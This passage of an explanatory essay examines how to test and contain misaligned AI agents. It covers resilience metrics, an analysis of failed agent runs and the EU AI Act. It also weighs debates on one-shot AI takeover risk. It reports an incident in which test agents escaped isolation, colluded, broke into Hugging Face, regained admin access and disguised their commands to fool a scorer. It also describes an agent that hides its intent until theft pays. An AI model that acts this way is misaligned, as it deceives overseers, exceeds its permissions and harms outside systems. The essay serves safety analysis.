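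Testers can also change what an agent is trying to achieve, which none of these tests does. They can make an agent deliberately misaligned by giving a model bad instructions or by training it on bad examples, as researchers did to create sleeper agents. The refund shop could train a copy of its payment agent to favour closing cases, connect it to a simulated bank and run it with the usual safeguards. The shop would then record how much the agent wrongly pays before someone stops it.

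Testers should score what an agent does separately from what it says. Yu and colleagues gave each run a 1 or 0 for safe words and another 1 or 0 for safe actions, then subtracted the action score from the word score. An agent that refuses to delete a record but then tries to delete it scores 1 for words and 0 for actions, a gap of 1.

An easier test doesn't require a misaligned agent. Software could change ten of the day's correct refusals to approvals, have the bank hold those payments, and count how many the clerk finds. A clerk who rechecks 20 random cases out of 1,000 would find at least one of the ten on only about 18 percent of days. But this test doesn't cover the persuasive notes a misaligned agent might write or any attempt to avoid the check.

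A deliberately misaligned agent can also be a poor stand-in for one whose misalignment arose naturally. A model that misbehaves only because it was instructed to may not use its full ability, which makes the safeguards look better than they are. Training can plant a more persistent fault, but testers can only plant faults they have thought of. A planted fault may also be unusually easy to detect, as the sleeper agents were. An agent that acquired a misaligned goal during ordinary training might have learned to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test.

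The results are therefore more informative when the safeguards fail. If a crude test agent can drain the simulated bank account, the shop has found a real weakness, but if the safeguards stop it, the shop knows only that they work against that agent. A pass would be more convincing if outsiders built several test agents and didn't tell the safeguards' designers how the agents work.

### The resilience curve

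After any of these tests, engineers can plot a resilience curve, which shows a system's performance over time as a share of its normal level. If *Q*(*t*) is performance at time *t* and full performance is 1, the service lost by time *T* is the area between the two:

lost service = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*

Suppose a fault leaves the refund team working at 40 percent of its normal rate for two hours and at 80 percent for another five. The loss is

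2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.2 service-hours

At about 42 claims an hour, roughly 92 refunds would be late. A complete outage of 2.2 hours would cause the same loss as 22 hours at 90 percent of normal performance, so engineers usually also report the depth and length of the drop.

*Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the resilience curve to earthquake research published in 2003, which treated the lost service as a triangle, with a sudden drop followed by a steady recovery. Real systems may decline gradually or stay at a low level for a while before repairs begin.

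Measurements also depend on where an analyst divides the curve. In the example, one analyst might say that the serious disruption lasted two hours, and another seven. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) describes models trained on simulated wireless network failures to mark the stages consistently. On simulated storms at an airport, which were not in the training data, the best models' estimates of overall resilience were off by an average of 1.65 to 9.56 percent.

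### A second curve for harm

*Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017) describes the area of lost service as a measure of "aggregate harm". This measure suits an electricity grid, where the harm comes from being without power, but not the payment agent, which does harm while providing full service.

Suppose the agent wrongly pays $2,000 a day for ten days before the shop suspends it. For the next two days, one clerk decides 160 of the 1,000 claims that arrive each day, and then a repaired agent takes over.

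| Period | Service level | Lost service by the end | Money wrongly paid by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10: faulty agent | 100 percent | 0 | $20,000 |
| Days 11–12: clerk only | 16 percent | 1.68 service-days | $20,000 |
| Day 13 onwards: repaired agent | 100 percent | 1.68 service-days | $20,000 |

The service curve shows perfect performance for ten days and a failure on the day the shop suspends the agent. A manager judged only by that curve would have a reason to leave the agent running. The shop therefore needs a second curve of the total harm so far, and a record of how much of that harm staff have repaired.

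Harm is harder to measure than service because the shop first has to find the wrong refunds. If a clerk rechecked 20 random claims a day and found ten wrong refunds in ten days, the 95 percent confidence interval for the daily loss would run from about $1,000 to $3,600, which is precise enough to show that the shop has a problem.

### Measuring how long a recovery lasts

A system may recover quickly and then fail again, so *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) uses two measures of resilience. Recoverability time is how long a system takes to regain a desired property after a disturbance, and durability time is how long it then keeps that property. A designer can require a system to recover within α hours and then keep the property for at least β hours.

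They apply both measures to what agents believe and to what they do. Suppose a courier begins marking parcels "delivered" when they reach a pickup point instead of the customer's door. The agents' beliefs have recovered when every agent knows about the change, and their actions have recovered when every agent takes it into account in deciding claims. Agents that change their beliefs on little evidence recover sooner but are more likely to be wrong and have to change them again.

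These measures need adjusting for misalignment. Alshammari and Bennis count an agent's actions as recovered when they are optimal for the agent's objective. By that standard, a payment agent whose objective is to close cases has recovered once it closes them efficiently again. The shop should define recovery by its own standard, such as an error rate below 1 percent on claims that clerks have rechecked. Retests after each later update show how long the recovery lasts.

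### Where errors enter long tasks

Recovery time includes the time before anyone reacts to a fault, which can be most of a long task. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and found that the fault typically entered early and became visible much later. The runs came from two public collections and covered six multi-agent systems. Claude read the whole record of each run and filled in a 38-field form, which included where the fault began, what evidence contradicted it and which safeguards could have reached it.

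In 34 runs, the fault entered while agents were carrying out steps, in 24 while they were planning, and in 13 when they received the task. The most common kind of fault was a wrong decision despite adequate information (42 percent), followed by an invented fact or result (26 percent).

In 68 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Something flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next step but kept the false belief behind it.

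| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence agents ignored | 70 |
| Requirements and limits fixed when the task begins | 64 |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 41 |
| Rule that stops agents making no progress | 38 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 |
| Human review | 31 |

These numbers are judgements about what might have helped, because Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the tasks with the safeguards in place. They also have no second set of human annotations to compare with Claude's. However, in 59 percent of the runs with a human label, Claude placed the origin within one step of the mistake people marked as decisive. Most tasks involved answering questions or programming, and none of the runs damaged an outside system, so the study is better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about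 bad values. A judge that points out ignored evidence would help an agent that had overlooked it, but might not change the behaviour of an agent that had a reason to ignore it.

The study also shows how a test can attribute a failure to the wrong component. In 25 of 58 runs in one collection, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then submitted an answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25 runs, the collection's labels listed a different agent as the cause.

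### What a test without failures proves

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on an agent's failure rate is about 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. An agent that failed at that rate would still fail about 1,000 times in a million tasks.

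The bound is also too low if the trials aren't independent. If the 3,000 trials consist of 100 situations repeated 30 times each, and the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, they count as only 100 trials, and the bound rises to about 3 percent, or 30,000 failures in a million tasks. Xu's 200 trials without a repeated action would give a bound of 1.5 percent if they were independent, but they reused a small set of recorded responses.

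Even with independent trials, the bound covers only how an agent behaves in tests, and it doesn't measure how bad a failure would be. A shop whose agent passes every test therefore still needs a cap on losses.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. One way to make a system robust is redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article doesn't require a second model or set a maximum recovery time.

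The Act's introductory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, explains that a fail-safe plan lets a system safely interrupt its operation when it detects certain anomalies or goes outside set boundaries. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs. Wrong refunds could have this effect if agents used them as precedents.

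The EU has postponed these rules, partly because the technical standards for meeting them aren't ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

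## Whether containment works against capable agents that pursue wrong goals

Unlike a worn bearing, an agent with the wrong goal might wait until no one is checking to misbehave, if it can tell when people are checking and can plan around them. Strategic misalignment means that an agent behaves well only because misbehaving wouldn't yet serve its goal. This undermines much of the evidence that engineers normally use to judge a safeguard.

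### An agent that waits

Suppose the shop's payment agent wants to move money to an account it controls. Continuing to work normally is worth 1 to the agent, succeeding is worth 10, and getting caught is worth 0. If its chance of success is *s*, trying is worth 10*s* on average, so the agent works normally until *s* exceeds 10 percent and then tries.

The shop tests the agent 3,000 times under conditions where *s* is 5 percent and sees no theft, so the usual formula puts the failure rate below about 0.1 percent. Then someone carelessly widens the agent's permissions, *s* rises to 20 percent, and the agent tries to steal at every opportunity. No number of tests under the old conditions would have revealed this. If the shop runs ten copies that check one another, all ten cross the threshold at the same time.

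Containment still has some value by the same calculation, because a limit that keeps *s* below 10 percent deters the agent even if nobody ever suspects the agent. But the shop doesn't know the threshold, and *s* also depends on the agent's ability, which may rise with each new model.

Another weakness of recovery is that it requires people who can still act. PocketOS got its data back because the command that deleted its other backups could not reach one set. An agent trying to prevent recovery would look for that set first.

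### The no-second-chance argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI take this reasoning to its extreme in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a supplement to the book, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they distinguish the time before AI could kill everyone or resist correction from the time after. They argue that developers can test their methods only in the first period but need them to work in the second, when a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

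Testing a contained AI to predict how it would act with real power has been compared to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still overpower him and deny him the job, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

Developers could test an AI by tricking it into thinking it had a real chance to take over, but this works only on an AI weak enough to fool, and one that could actually take over will be stronger. They could also use an AI's internal activity to predict what it would do, but the prediction would depend on an untested theory of how minds change as they become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares reject having several superintelligences police one another because that scheme would also have to work the first time.

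Yudkowsky claims in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". If so, fallback modes, rollback and retraining can't help with the failure that matters most.

### Replies from people who expect warnings

Critics mostly accept that some failures would be final, but they expect to learn more from earlier failures than Yudkowsky does. The comments on his 2026 post *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quote several critics. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects developers to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks notes that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Joe Carlsmith suggests that people might learn from catching AIs that attempt to take over.

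A defender of Yudkowsky replies by comparing the problem to that of an artist who has to pay rent. Selling paintings brings in money, but the artist needs to know whether it will bring in enough. Another commenter treats the problem as one of control, in which a system is lost once it goes off course faster than anyone can correct it. On that view, the dispute is about how fast a superintelligence would go off course and how fast people could correct it, and neither side has measured either speed.

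*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book describes reactors and spacecraft that had accidents but not the many that worked, and that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single fatal threshold. A commenter replies that even if progress is gradual, developers will at some point have to use lessons from failures they survived to prevent one they wouldn't survive.

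Gradual progress helps most with faults that appear early, as cheating and carelessness have. It helps less with an agent that waits to act, because the agent produces no failures to learn from. But such an agent could misjudge its chances and act too soon, which would give developers a valuable warning. Lawfare's review of the book lists what happens before the first superhuman system as one of three questions it leaves open, along with how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

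Another reply is to avoid relying on one powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed getting the same benefits from many AI services, each with a limited task. A translation service that can't spend money or change its own permissions has little chance of taking over anything. The proposal works only if the services stay limited and don't combine their abilities.

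### When safeguards cause accidents

Safeguards can also fail when no agent is working against them. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling.

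Perrow argued that such accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that people neither expect nor can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

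Each added safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, engineers had installed metal plates as an extra safety measure. In 1966 a piece of plate broke loose and blocked coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The US Air Force kept an armed bomber flying near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles away. If one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, the accident could have looked like an attack on the base.

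Sagan wrote that each extra guard at a nuclear site might be a thief. AI checkers raise the same problem. Suppose a payment agent has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault each year, and each checker independently misses a tenth of such faults. Each checker can also release payments itself, which adds a 0.1 percent chance of an equally serious failure. One checker cuts the total risk from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent, and a second cuts it to 0.3 percent. A third raises it slightly, to 0.31 percent, and a fourth to 0.4 percent. Checkers that can only delay payments would add much less risk.

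### The reply from high-reliability research

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all of which had few serious accidents despite dangerous work. They credited constant training, people who watched one another's work, and authority that moved to whoever knew most about the problem. On a carrier, for example, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing.

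These findings challenge Perrow's view that organisations can't combine the central control needed for a fast response with the local freedom needed to handle surprises. Dulac, Marais and Leveson consider Perrow too pessimistic and the Berkeley researchers too optimistic. In their view, air traffic control is safe partly because its designers loosened the coupling, for example by keeping aircraft far apart.

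The refund shop could have a normal accident even with no misaligned agent and every safeguard working as designed. Suppose it has a detector that suspends the payment agent when claims rise sharply, and software that reopens any claim left unanswered for a day, so that no customer is forgotten. A false alarm suspends the agent, and the clerk can decide only 160 of the day's 1,000 claims. The next day, the software reopens the other 840 and 1,000 new claims arrive, so the detector counts 1,840 and keeps the agent suspended. On the third day it counts 2,680.

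Perrow's theory suggests loosening the coupling, for instance by having the detector ignore reopened claims. The Berkeley research suggests letting the clerk switch off the reopening software and practising for a day when that is needed. The shop can do both. Neither measure is enough if the payment agent understands the loop, because the agent could deliberately set off the detector and overload the clerk with claims that the agent wants approved without much thought.

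### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. The company ran tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

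The agents' isolation failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of its production data-processing systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 percent of the agents involved used an internal research model trained to be persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

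Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and could remove confidential information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

### What the agents were trying to do

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's tests had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93 percent were among those 198.

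OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't checking transcripts in this way, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

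Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This is a problem for any plan that relies on separate agents having separate interests. It is weaker evidence against Drexler's proposal, because these agents were copies of two models with broad skills, while Drexler proposes using varied services with narrow skills.

The agents also tampered with evidence. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The cases the investigators found were small tests aimed at the scorer, and they saw little reasoning about deceiving people, but the tampering could also mislead people who read the transcripts. The investigators analysed most of this material with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

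Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. At least one refused to join. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan complied. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said that every destructive cloud command the agents gave was only a simulation. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

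### More than six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it |
| 5–6 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, and rebuilt it |
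| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet and set up new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which then shut them out |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the break-in |

The rebuild erased the agents' messages but left the models unchanged. OpenAI later found that the research model had learned during training to improvise communication channels. The rebuild therefore delayed the problem by only about a day.

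Hugging Face did better. Its monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The company then closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company did this before it knew who was responsible.

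But the attack was already shrinking when Hugging Face shut the agents out. Many agents, including all eleven of the main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. The incident therefore doesn't show that Hugging Face could have contained the attack at full strength.

Safeguards also interfered with one another, much as Perrow's theory predicts. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

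OpenAI's recovery took longer. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. On 25 July the company stopped all use and training of the research model.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the June alert also reached people, and they let the test continue. A new rule may matter more. After a severe alert, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they no longer need proof of danger before they act.

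### How close this came to a final failure

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose it without an AI gaining it. OpenAI lost control of its tests in this sense, but it could still shut down the model. The incident supports the view that failures will be visible and survivable. It also shows that an organisation can receive several warnings and still not respond in time.

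In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that compared with known cheating six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, leading agents will be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models, while the company handed them more of its work. Her estimate is a personal judgement about what agents could do. She thinks recovery would become doubtful once the agents controlled the systems that people would use to find and remove them. She fears there may be no other warning as clear as this incident.

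### Whether safeguards encourage people to take more risk

Risk compensation means people take more risk because they feel protected. When researchers in Munich compared taxis with and without antilock brakes in the 1980s, the two groups had similar accident rates, apparently because drivers with the better brakes drove more aggressively. But the effect can be small. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that seat belts saved lives in the United States and found no significant evidence that they made drivers more careless.

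There is little direct evidence on whether companies that use AI agents take fewer other precautions when they trust containment. OpenAI relied on isolation when it tested models without their usual safeguards, which fits that pattern. But it also had to remove those safeguards to measure the models' abilities, so we can't tell whether it would have been more cautious if it had trusted the isolation less. Anthropic openly makes a similar trade by letting an agent in its sandbox work with fewer approvals because the agent can reach less.

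Running more agents doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of a cap. If a cap reduces the average loss per incident from $10,000 to $2,500, a company would have to run more than four times as many agents before its total losses rose. But if the cap doesn't affect rare catastrophes, running more agents makes one more likely. Suppose each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe. If a company felt safe enough to go from 100 agents to 200, its yearly risk of catastrophe would rise from about 1 to 2 percent, but its managers would see only that ordinary losses had fallen by half.

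### Where the engineering analogy holds, weakens and fails

| Kind of misalignment | Example | Comparison with ordinary faults |
|---|---|---|
| A steady habit that doesn't respond to safeguards | The payment agent that pays when in doubt | Holds: limits, random checks and repair work much as they do for faulty software |
| A search for ways around obstacles, sometimes with other agents | The agents that attacked Hugging Face | Weakens: limits still reduce harm, but failures are no longer random or independent |
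| Good behaviour until the agent can win | The payment agent that waits for a chance to steal | Fails: clean tests prove little, and the agent may attack the means of recovery |

Which row applies to an agent depends on its abilities and situation as well as its goal. A payment agent with a bad habit moves to the second row if it starts splitting payments to avoid a limit. The agents in the July attack came close to the third row when they worked on falsifying their records. But they were trying to fool a scorer, and they left plenty of evidence that people could find.

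No known incident clearly shows a deployed agent waiting for a chance to take over. This is reassuring if today's agents are bad at hiding such plans, but we would also see no incidents if agents were hiding them well.

Before giving an agent access that could cause irreversible harm, a company therefore has to consider what the agent could do with that access if it tried, not only how it has behaved. The refund shop can judge this fairly well because its bank enforces the daily cap whatever the agent's motives. The shop could no longer rely on the cap if a future agent could break into the bank's systems.
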